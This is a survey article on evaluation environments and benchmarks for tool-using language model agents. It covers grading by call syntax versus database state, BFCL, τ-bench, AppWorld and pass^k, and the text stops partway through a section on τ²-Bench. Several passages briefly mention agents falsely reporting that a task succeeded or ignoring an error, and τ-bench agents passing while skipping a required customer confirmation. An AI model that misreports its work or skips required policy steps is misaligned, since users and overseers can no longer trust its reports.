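# Evaluation environments for tool-using language model agents: API-based and grounded settings

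## What an evaluation environment for an agent consists of

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading an observation, choosing an action, and reading the result before choosing again. Its actions are usually tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, though some agents move a mouse and press keys instead. Companies use agents for customer requests, spreadsheets, software and websites, and researchers have built many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure their performance. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the loop they run. Some score the text of the model's tool call without running it. Others start a working copy of a shop's website or a complete desktop computer, let the agent operate it, and inspect the records and files afterwards.

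A text-only evaluation grades what the model writes without running anything, which makes it inexpensive and easy to repeat. But because none of the agent's actions are carried out, it has no chance to click the wrong button or overlook an error message. It is less clear how much those failures matter and whether text-only scores already predict them. Even asking these questions requires some care about what an environment is.

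### The loop and what surrounds it

A model on its own only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the prompt, offers tools, carries out tool calls, stores notes and enforces limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model and a revised harness jointly with finishing web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model.

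The environment is separate from the harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the world the agent interacts with for training or evaluation, as opposed to the infrastructure that hosts the agent. The following table lists the parts of an environment that a designer has to specify to turn a small request, "Move Tuesday's meeting with Ana to 3 pm," into a test.

| Part | Symbol | In the calendar task |
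|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | | The sentence "Move Tuesday's meeting with Ana to 3 pm" |
| Starting state | $s_0$ | A calendar with "Budget with Ana" on Tuesday 8 December 2026, 11:00 to 11:45, and the week's other meetings |
| Observation | $o_t$ | What the agent receives at step $t$: a list of events, an error message, a picture of the page |
| Action | $a_t$ | What the agent does at step $t$: a call, a click, a reply to the user |
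| Transition rule | $T$ | How the calendar changes when an action arrives |
| Stopping rule | | The agent declares that it has finished, or it runs out of steps |
| Grader | | Whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded |

The core of the notation is one line:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

Applying an action to the current state produces the next state. The agent never sees the state $s_t$ directly. It receives an observation $o_t$, which is a partial view of the state, and must choose an action $a_t$ based on its history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. The complete record of one attempt is called a trajectory. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the general form, a partially observable Markov decision process. In this form, the outcome of an action may be random, so $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,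 a_t)$ assigns a probability to each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent must act without seeing the full state, which is what causes agents trouble.

The designer decides how much to include in the state $s$, and this choice limits which failures the environment can expose. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments automatically, reduces the state to the contents of a few mock databases in memory. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) treats much more as hidden state, including the user's real intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the running condition of every service. Suppose a calendar service goes down for ten seconds in the middle of a request. An environment whose state is only a database cannot represent the outage, so it cannot reveal that an agent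 would respond by creating the meeting twice.

Most designers want the transition rule to be deterministic, so that every agent faces the same test. Li and colleagues avoid the real world because nobody can rerun it, and also for reasons of cost, safety and privacy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a test in which a fixed random seed determines all the data on the websites, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Exact repetition still fails for commercial models, because they run on their makers' servers and may vary there. Some environments include randomness on purpose. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) pairs a deterministic database with a simulated customer, played by a language model that may word the same request differently each time. It therefore uses the measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts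 at the same task.

The stopping rule affects scores. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents on desktop tasks, an attempt ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The limit in the paper's experiments was 15, so an agent that needed more steps failed the task.

A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic divides graders into programs, models and people. A program can check whether the meeting now starts at 15:00. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they reject valid results that their author did not foresee. A language model can judge whether the agent's closing message was clear and courteous, but its verdicts vary between runs, and designers need to calibrate them against human ones. Human judgment is the standard for quality, but it is slow and expensive. Any of the three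 can look at the trajectory, the state left behind, or both, and the two can disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent says that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Judging an attempt by the state it leaves behind is called state-based grading.

Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) presents a working version of the calendar test, the Calendar Gym, which simulates a calendar service with more than 25 tools. Each session has its own database, so many agents can run at once without changing one another's data. Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* describes a configuration file that covers most of the table above: the user's prompt, a file that fills the database at the start, and database queries that check the result. The configuration also lists the tools the agent should use,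 but only for tracking. In *EnterpriseOps Gym*, another collection with calendar tasks, each dataset row contains a whole test, including a setting that resets the database between runs.

### One request, four tests

The simplest way to test a model on the request is to let it answer in words. Without tools, it may falsely write "I have moved your meeting with Ana to 3 pm", or it may explain how to move it. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the second pattern, in which the model lists steps, beginning with "open the calendar", and the person carries them out. A grader can judge whether the reply fits the request. This tests comprehension and some general knowledge of calendars, and it catches a model that misreads the request or gives instructions for the wrong program. But a grader cannot tell a true report from a false one, because there is no calendar to check it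 against.

For the second test, the designer gives the model a description of the calendar's functions and compares the call that it writes with a reference. Borrowing a function name from Turing's calendar and simplifying the arguments, the reference might be:

`events_update(eventId="evt_417", start="2026-12-08T15:00", end="2026-12-08T15:45")`

Now the model has to choose the right function, fill in every argument and keep to the format, and it can fail at each. If it picks `events_insert`, the calendar will have two meetings with Ana. If it changes only the start, the meeting begins at 15:00 and ends at 11:45. It can also write "3 pm" as 03:00, or as 15:00 in the wrong time zone. All of these errors appear in the written call, so a text-only test catches them.

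But the model's calls are never run, so the designer must put the event's identifier, its length and today's date in the prompt instead of leaving the model to find them. The comparison can also reject good work. A sensible agent would begin by listing Tuesday's events, but a strict grader that expects an update would mark this as an error. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, and Xie and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier tests that compared an agent's actions with recorded ones because they penalise every valid route except the recorded one.

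A third test connects the call to a calendar database. The agent gets only the request and the tools, so it has to ask for Tuesday's events, find the right one in the reply, copy `evt_417` into the update, read the response and decide whether the work is finished. Many programs offer their functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. An MCP request carries the name of a tool and its arguments, much like the line above. Since July 2026 the protocol has kept no session between requests, but the calendar database still stores its events. A server that needs to connect several calls can give the model an identifier to pass back in the next call. The maintainers now prefer this arrangement because the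 model can see the identifier, though the model can also copy it wrongly.

Executing the call can fail in ways that writing it cannot. There may be two people named Ana, or the agent may lack permission to change a meeting that somebody else owns. Another meeting may already occupy 3 pm, or the agent may ignore an error from the service and report success. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four stages. An attempted action is one that the agent has issued; an accepted call has been acknowledged by the interface; a committed effect appears in the target state; and a verified effect has also passed a check against the requirement. For "Budget with Ana", a text-only test ends at the attempted action, but the user cares whether the row in the database shows 15:00.

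Checking that row is easy, but it is hard to decide how much else to check. The sample check in Turing's article counts the database rows that meet a condition and passes only if there is exactly one. A similar query that checked only whether `evt_417` starts at 15:00 would pass an agent that had also deleted Wednesday's meetings. Yao and colleagues compare the whole final database with the expected one, which catches the deletion but requires every task to be written so that only one final database is right.

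In the fourth test the agent has no calendar functions. It gets a screenshot of a calendar page and operates the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use with a mouse and keyboard. It must recognise which coloured block is the meeting with Ana, work out its pixel position and output an action such as `click(612, 388)`. Then it looks at the next screenshot, finds the time field in the form that has opened, replaces 11:00 with 3:00 PM, and saves. Linking a description such as "the Save button" to the right place in an image is called visual grounding. *AutoEval* (2025) splits a similar request, to add an event named "work" at 5 pm, into five screen conditions, and an agent can get stuck before any of them: the calendar's main page is visible, the page for creating an event is visible, the title field contains "work", the time reads 5:00PM, and a details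 page shows both the title and the time.

Using the page adds more possible failures. The agent may click on the neighbouring meeting. The page may be showing next week, so that an accurate click still edits the wrong Tuesday. The agent may type into a field that isn't active, or a pop-up may cover the button. It may also fill in the form correctly but stop without pressing Save, so that the final screenshot looks right but the database is unchanged. If the page writes to the same database as the tools of the third test, the same query can grade both routes, which allows a fair comparison between them.

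The second and third tests each contain the one before, but the fourth, which uses a GUI, does not. An agent that clicks never needs `evt_417`, never writes a date in machine format and cannot misspell an argument. Depending on the page, changing the start may shift the end automatically. A GUI also restricts the agent to the actions the page offers, so some of the mistakes from the second test are impossible because the page has no control for them. Whether an agent scores lower through the GUI therefore has to be measured.

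### Two meanings of "grounded"

People who write about agents say "grounded" of several things. For Anthropic, groundedness checks establish whether retrieved sources support an agent's claims. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) asks whether agents acquire a "grounded model" of their environment or only learn tricks that complete tasks, and it tests this with 1,967 questions about 30 environments, separately from the tasks themselves. In talk about benchmarks the word most often runs together two other differences. One is whether the environment executes actions, so that they have consequences. The other is whether the agent must perceive a page, a screen or an image in order to know what to do. The two vary independently, as the calendar shows:

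| | Agent receives text or data | Agent must perceive a page, screen or image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing runs | A written call, compared with a reference | A saved screenshot, with the question where to click |
| Actions run and have consequences | Calls on the calendar database | Clicks on the live calendar page |

The customer-service test by Yao and colleagues belongs in the lower left cell because its databases change with every booking or refund, a wrong call does damage within the test, and the agent receives no images. An environment can belong in the lower right cell without having a GUI. The agents in *EgoBench* (2026) act through ordinary tool calls on a database, but they learn what the user is dealing with from first-person video. The paper's notation therefore separates observations from the tools and user, $O$, from the video, $V$.

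The boundary between the columns is less sharp than it looks in the table, because agents can read a GUI as text through the accessibility tree, a listing of the elements on a page that browsers build for screen readers. MDN's *Accessibility tree* gives four properties that an element can have there: a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (checked, collapsed). Zhou and colleagues let agents read web pages in this form, with a number in front of each element, so an agent writes `click [1582]` to press "Add to Cart". Because the agent chooses the button from a list, it can't miss by twenty pixels, but it can still edit the wrong week or forget to save. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model trained to predict what an environment will return, describes Android phones, websites and desktops entirely through such text, so an environment can have a GUI without containing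 any images.

A command-line interface (CLI), where typed commands operate a program, falls on the left. Commands have real and sometimes drastic effects, and the terminal returns text.

The terms are clearest when they keep the two differences separate. In an API-only setting (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a program offers to other programs), the agent acts only through structured calls, which the environment executes and answers with text or data. In a grounded setting, the agent must read a page, screen, image or running application and act on what it finds there. If a model does well on written calls and badly on live web pages, the two tests sit at the upper left and lower right of the table, so they differ in both ways. The gap between the scores therefore can't show whether the model has trouble reading the page or coping with the consequences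 of its actions. Anyone weighing the evidence about text-only tests has to classify each benchmark on both dimensions, and the most informative comparisons are between benchmarks that differ on only one.

### From written calls to whole desktops

The basic interface is older than language model agents. OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit for training programs by trial and reward, gave each environment a `reset` function, which starts it afresh, and a `step` function, which takes an action and returns an observation. Its environments were mostly games and simulated control problems. Zhou and colleagues kept this style of interface for their websites, and so did OpenEnv, the framework from Meta and Hugging Face that includes the Calendar Gym.

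Work on tool use by language models began with writing calls to tools. Xu and colleagues trace it through three systems and tests from 2023, Toolformer, API-Bank and Gorilla, in which models called tools as well as producing text. The tools were given in advance, and the difficulty was using them correctly. Also in 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave agents 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. When a task changed something on a site, they checked the result in the site's own data. Their best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people. A year later, Xie and colleagues tested agents on whole desktops, where the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. In an API-only setting, Yao and colleagues measured GPT-4o at about 61% on retail tasks and 35% on airline tasks. These early results come from models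 that are now several generations old.

Since then the environments have become less passive. *τ²-Bench* (2025) lets the simulated customer use tools too. In its telecom tasks the agent can enable roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can toggle mobile data on the simulated phone, so the agent must talk the customer through it. OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the desktop test, includes tasks whose conditions change while the agent works. In one, according to Xu and colleagues, new budget limits arrive through a team chat while the agent is filling in a purchase order. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task in the company's latency simulations, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The tasks differ from those of 2024, so the rise from 12% to 73% does not measure progress on one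 scale, but the recent scores do show that agents can now complete many computer tasks.

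## Tests that grade the tool call itself

When a test grades only the written call, its accuracy depends on how a program decides whether the call is right. This is hard because two calls can differ in every argument and still do the same thing.

### Comparing a call with a reference

Comparing the raw text would not work, since `f(a=1, b=2)` and `f(b=2, a=1)` are the same call. Graders therefore parse the text into a syntax tree, with the function's name at the root and the arguments as branches. Text that doesn't parse fails at once. Otherwise the grader compares the name with the reference, looks for missing or unknown arguments, and checks each value against a list of acceptable ones:

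$$\text{pass} \iff f = f^{*}, \quad R \subseteq X \subseteq P, \quad v_x \in A_x \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

Here $f$ is the function the model named and $f^{*}$ is the function in the reference. $X$ is the set of arguments the model supplied, $R$ is the set it had to supply, and $P$ is the set the function accepts. Each value $v_x$ must be in the list $A_x$.

The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, reproduces a BFCL answer key about the area of a triangle. The key accepts only 10 for the base and 5 for the height. For the unit, it accepts "units" or an empty string, which means the model may omit the argument.

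A second BFCL task, from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, shows where the method is strict. A user has a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the chance of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The function needs the number of trials `n`, successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The table compares the reference call with four others a model might write, assuming the tool list also includes a permutation function.

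| Call | What happened | Syntax-tree match | Comparison of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | Correct | Pass | Pass |
| `calc_permutations(n=20, k=5)` | Wrong tool | Fail | Fail |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5)` | Missing argument | Fail | Fail, with an error |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.1667)` | Invented value | Fail | Fail |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` | Valid alternative | Fail | Pass |

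A model would supply the invented value if it assumed a fair die. The function would run normally and return about 12.9% instead of 0.13%. The last call counts the fifteen rolls that are *not* sixes, each with probability 0.4, and gives the same answer as the reference. A syntax-tree match rejects it because 15 is not an allowed value for `k`, but a test that runs both calls and compares the results accepts it, as long as rounding doesn't change the final digit.

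Grading a call by executing it can miss errors too. If Tuesday and Wednesday are both free, a calendar query for the wrong day returns the same empty list as a query for the right one. Execution also requires a working copy of every function, whereas checking the call's syntax tree requires only a description of the function. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present the ability to scale to thousands of functions as a main advantage of their syntax-tree method.

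### Gorilla, API-Bank and the first leaderboard

BFCL grew out of *Gorilla*, an earlier Berkeley project. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public libraries, and had GPT-4 write ten user requests for each. More than 40 of the models can classify an image, so ordinary program tests could not determine which answers were right. The researchers therefore compared syntax trees, checking only the arguments that identify the model. A call to `torch.hub.load` with `pytorch/vision` and `densenet121` passed regardless of the optional argument `pretrained`, even though the wrong value would give the user an untrained network.

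The Gorilla team also distinguished hallucinations, which are calls that match nothing in the database, from errors, which are real calls that are wrong for the request. On the Torch Hub library, GPT-4 without documentation got 38.7% of calls right, hallucinated 36.6% and made errors in 24.7%. With the correct page of documentation in the prompt, hallucinations fell to 0.5%, but a third of the calls were still wrong. GPT-3.5, Claude and the team's own Gorilla model also got between 63% and 67% right under those conditions. Some of the requests or reference answers were probably flawed, since four different models had the answer in the prompt and still scored nearly the same.

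*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) runs the calls instead. It has 73 working functions and 314 annotated dialogues containing 753 calls. A predicted call counts as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotators' call and returns the same result. To keep the test repeatable, the benchmark uses search engine results stored at a fixed date. GPT-4 got 63.7% of calls right when the prompt described the available functions, but only 37.0% when it first had to find the function with a keyword search. Failed searches made up about two thirds of its errors. GPT-4 scored 70.0% on requests that needed planning and several calls, which should be harder, but that category has only 50 dialogues.

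The first BFCL had appeared by March 2024, when Willison (2024), in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, noted that the BFCL team's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. According to the project's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 1 covered single calls, several calls at once, and the choice among several functions. Version 2 added functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format.

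### What a BFCL score now measures

V4 dates from July 2025. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the weights of V4's five groups. EvalScope also lists the number of tasks in each subset, and these add up as follows.

| Group | Scored tasks | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% | Write calls for prepared requests in Python, Java or JavaScript |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% | Write calls for requests and functions that users contributed |
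| Hallucination | 1,124 | 10% | Make no call when no available function fits |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | Carry out a series of requests, some with a missing function or argument |
| Agentic | 665 | 40% | Search the web, or store facts in a memory and find them later |

In one hallucination task, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available function computes body mass index, so the model passes if it doesn't call the function.

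The multi-turn tasks run the calls. According to EvalScope, each turn ends with two checks. The first compares the state of the simulated system, such as its files, with the expected state. The second checks that the necessary calls were made and allows extra ones, such as listing a directory twice. A turn that exceeds 20 steps fails. The agentic tasks also run calls, and the web-search tasks use a live commercial search service, so their results can change from month to month.

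In BFCL V4, single written calls (and the decision not to write one) make up 71% of the scored tasks but only 30% of the overall score. The other 70% of the score comes from tasks in which calls return results. The overall score therefore no longer measures how well a model writes calls, and only the subset scores can be used for that.

Scores differ sharply between those subsets. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports 95.75% on simple Python calls, 63.5% on the basic multi-turn tasks, 38.5% when the user has left out a required argument, and 16.1% on memory that stores facts under keys. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 46.5% on web search and 25.6% on memory, according to *AgenticQwen* (2026). Scores had risen by September, when *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reported a specially trained model at 70.5% on basic multi-turn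 tasks, 51.0% with a missing argument, 59.0% on web search and 64.5% on key-value memory. These are research and open-weight models, and the leading commercial ones may well do better, so the figures are more useful for seeing which categories are hard than for judging the best current performance. In October 2026, *Agent-Reflex* (2026) still warned that a model can be close to perfect on the non-live calls while failing the multi-turn categories.

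### Wrong tool, wrong argument, ignored result

The main advantage of grading individual calls is that it shows where the agent went wrong. In a selection error, the agent picks the wrong tool, invents one or fails to call one it needs. In an argument error, it leaves out a value or supplies one that is malformed or incorrect. Developers can use the more common type of error to decide whether to rewrite the list of tools or the descriptions of their arguments. They can't decide this if they only know that a booking failed at the end of a long task.

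Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured what happens when such errors occur inside a chain. In their synthetic tasks, each tool turns one whole number into another by a formula that the model cannot see. Whether the new number is odd or even determines which tool comes next, and the model has to choose that tool and copy the number into it. The chains ran to eight calls. Noorain and colleagues scored each step once with a correct history supplied, as a static test would, and once with the history that the model itself had produced. If $p$ is the accuracy with a correct history and $g$ the accuracy with the model's own, the loss due to earlier mistakes is

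$$L = 1 - \frac{g}{p}$$

On chains of six calls, Llama-3.1-8B had $p = 0.572$ and $g = 0.179$, a loss of 69%. Allam-2-7B lost 68%. With a correct history, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy declined only gently as the chains grew, so longer prompts cannot explain the loss. But only these two small models had such steep losses. Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 19% on a dozen chains. The study also provides little evidence about argument errors. All 389 errors that models made with a correct history were selection errors, because filling in the arguments only required copying a number from the previous line, which was too easy.

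Its most useful result is that grading calls against the reference can hide a model's recovery from a mistake. If a model picks the wrong tool at step two and receives 48 where the reference has 31, every later call will contain the wrong number and count as a failure, even if the model follows the odd-or-even rule perfectly from then on. Models took 869 steps after making a mistake, and the grader marked none of them correct. A model that repaired a fifth of its mistakes would have scored zero on these steps, just like one that repaired none. The 69% therefore reflects how often Llama had already made a mistake, not how badly a mistake impaired it afterwards.

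To separate the two, Noorain and colleagues rescored the stored answers and gave credit for any call that followed correctly from the number the model actually had. Under this scoring, an earlier mistake cut later accuracy by 15% for Llama and 32% for Allam, compared with 100% under the fixed reference. The intervals are wide (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%). A drawback of the new rule is that a model can earn credit for a series of calls and still give the wrong final number. It is unclear how far the problem extends to BFCL-style tasks, because an agent that has lost track of a calendar entry can list Tuesday's events again and recover the value in the reference. The synthetic chains never allow this kind of recovery.

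A model may also make a perfect call and then not use the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price. The model must then write its answer without further calls. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools for questions that don't need them. A fixed rule and two language models each label every attempt, and the majority label is used.

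Grok-4.3 scored highest of 19 models, handling 86.3% of the tool-requiring tasks cleanly, although its lead over the next model was within the margin of error. It skipped the call in 11.8% of these tasks and ignored the returned value in 1.7%, whereas Llama-3.1-8B ignored the value in 30.4%. Llama-3.1-8B also skipped the call in another fifth of the tasks, so it ignored the result in more than a third of the tasks where it called the tool. A grader that checked only the calls would have missed the ignored results. In the control tasks, Llama-3.1-70B called a tool unnecessarily 77.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B never did, so size does not explain the difference.

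Soni's grading method shows how brittle exact rules are when applied to sentences. The two judges jointly overruled the fixed rule in 8.4% of judgments, often because a model had reported the right value in different words, and the average score rose from 71.1% to 75.0%. The design also treats trusting the tool as correct. An agent that declined to repeat a returned share price because it found the price implausible would be marked as ignoring the result, though a real brokerage might want that behaviour. ToolFailBench therefore measures whether models use tool results, but not whether they can recognise bad ones.

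### How far call accuracy predicts success on whole tasks

Grading written calls takes few resources and is repeatable, but it treats harmless and harmful mistakes alike. Listing the wrong day's events and deleting them each count as one failed call, though only the deletion harms the user. A test that ends after one call also can't show whether an agent keeps acting after the work is done or recovers after reading an error message. Whether these omissions matter depends on how well accuracy on single calls predicts success on whole tasks.

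In a simple model, task success follows directly from call accuracy. If each call is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and no mistake can be repaired, then a task of $n$ calls succeeds with probability $p^n$. Over twenty calls, 99% accuracy yields 82% success and 95% accuracy only 36%. Even if these assumptions held, current tests would be too imprecise to predict success on long tasks well. BFCL has 400 simple Python tasks, so Qwen3-32B's score of 95.75% has a sampling error of about two points in either direction. Over twenty calls, that range corresponds to success rates from 28% to 63%.

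*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* comes closest to a direct test. It gives single-call and multi-turn scores for several versions of one model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. That model was trained to write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and the training nearly destroyed its ability to call tools. Further training on examples of tool use in Lean restored some of that ability. The table compares those versions with Qwen3-32B.

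| Model | Simple Python calls | Live requests, several functions to choose from | Basic multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.75% | 80.72% | 63.5% |
| Prover, before further training | 10.75% | 5.13% | 0% |
| Prover + 100 examples | 93.50% | 70.85% | 17.5% |
| Prover + 1,000 | 92.00% | 71.04% | 27.5% |
| Prover + 18,000 | 91.00% | 67.43% | 9.5% |
| Prover + 120,000 | 83.75% | 64.96% | 2.0% |

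A model that cannot write calls completes no multi-turn tasks. After training on a hundred examples, the prover scored within about two points of Qwen3-32B on simple calls but remained far behind on multi-turn tasks. It also called a function in most cases where none fitted, scoring 21.7% on the prepared irrelevance tasks. Before the extra training, when it hardly called anything, it scored 95.8% on them.

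Compounding errors might explain part of the gap. Based on the simple Python scores, each multi-turn task would need more than fifty calls for small differences to add up to a gap this large. Based on the harder live requests, it would need about ten, which is not unreasonable for a conversation of several turns. Compounding is a weaker explanation for the later versions. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, multi-turn success rose by ten points, even though accuracy barely changed on live requests and fell slightly on simple calls. Multi-turn success here therefore depended on something the single-call scores did not measure. These models were narrowly trained on proofs, which is unusual, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary agents.

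## Simulated applications and customers: grading the records left behind

To find out whether an agent's calls achieved anything, designers build a small simulated company or set of apps, let the calls change the databases, and check the records afterwards. Almost all of these environments are API-only, but the agent still has to keep track of what its earlier calls changed, and often has to deal with a customer too.

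### Everyday apps and agents that write programs

Trivedi, Khot and colleagues released AppWorld in 2024. It imitates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld to train small models, the apps offer 457 functions and store their data in 101 tables with 370,000 rows. The data describe about 100 invented people. *Position* (2026), which also uses AppWorld, notes that these people have relatives and roommates, so a task can depend on who lives with whom.

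The agent acts by writing Python code. Suppose a user wants to pay back everyone who covered part of the electricity bill. An agent limited to one call at a time would look up each debt and send each payment separately. In AppWorld it can write a loop, shown here with simplified function names:

```
for debt in splitwise.show_debts(label="electricity"):
    venmo.send_money(to=debt.person, amount=debt.amount)
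```

The loop saves steps, but it changes the databases while it runs. If the program crashes after the second payment and the bill-splitting app still lists every debt, an agent that runs the code again will pay two people twice. A grader that only reads the code cannot detect this error, because the same code was correct for the original databases.

AppWorld has 750 tasks based on 250 scenarios. A typical solution takes about 50 lines of code and nearly ten calls. A challenge set of 417 tasks uses apps that don't appear in the training tasks.

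The grader has to accept different programs that do the same job, and it also has to notice damage. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, credit AppWorld's tests with doing both. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for business software, shows a general way to do this. Its grader computes the difference between the complete starting state and the complete final state:

$$\Delta = \text{Diff}(S_{\text{start}}, S_{\text{end}})$$

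For the electricity bill, $\Delta$ should contain one payment per roommate and nothing else. A duplicate payment would appear in $\Delta$, and so would a deleted email, even if the designer never thought to check the mailbox. However, the designer has to decide which differences are harmless, such as a new "last opened" time on a message.

ToolSandbox, which Lu, Holleis and colleagues also published in 2024, adds a conversation with a user played by a language model. The simulated user can answer an agent's unexpected question, whereas a recorded dialogue would give an irrelevant reply because the user's next line is fixed. ToolSandbox's tools are stateful, so the result of a call can depend on earlier calls. According to *τ²-Bench*, ToolSandbox uses these tools to measure an agent's progress in finer steps than success or failure.

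### A customer, a policy and one correct outcome

The best-known benchmark with simulated customers is τ-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra. Its retail domain has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and its airline domain has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

The agent's prompt contains a policy document with the company's rules. The software enforces some of these rules. If the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, for example, the function returns an error. The agent has to apply the others itself. An airline passenger's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, but the booking function accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

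Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy matters by removing it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is weaker evidence than a good airline score that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules.

The simulated customer follows instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants the one that saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. She sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

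The grader multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first check passes if the final database is identical to the expected one, which here means that the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second passes if the agent's messages contain the required information, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up any records along the way.

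Since only one final database counts as correct, the instructions must specify details such as which card the customer prefers. To find instructions that omitted such details, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with low success rates. An agent can pass without following the policy. The retail policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks.

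Some failures develop over several turns. In one attempt, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items", and GPT-4o immediately exchanged the first. The policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the second item could no longer be exchanged. The first call ran without an error, but GPT-4o should have found out what else the customer wanted before making it.

### One success or many

A company whose agent serves thousands of customers needs to know whether it will succeed every time. For this purpose Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which requires success in all $k$ attempts. If the agent tries a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

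$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only successes. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ means the average over all tasks.

Pass@k is a measure from code generation that asks for at least one success in $k$ attempts. Its estimate is one minus the share of choices that contain only failures:

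$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at one task. Of the 70 ways to choose four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The agent failed only twice, so any four attempts include a success and pass@4 is 100%.

| $k$ | All $k$ succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
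|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler and gives 32% instead of 21%, but this method's estimates are too high on average because the observed rate, here 75%, is noisy. The formula with binomial coefficients corrects for this, although it gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than $k$ successes.

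Averaging over tasks also shows whether an agent fails mostly on particular tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks reliably and rarely completed others.

### Customers with phones and a bank with 698 documents

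In the telecom domain of *τ²-Bench*, only the customer can operate the simulated phone. The agent has 13 functions for the company's records, and the customer has 30 for the phone. A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it (switch airplane mode on), repair it (switch it off) and check the result (the phone has service). The combinations give 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

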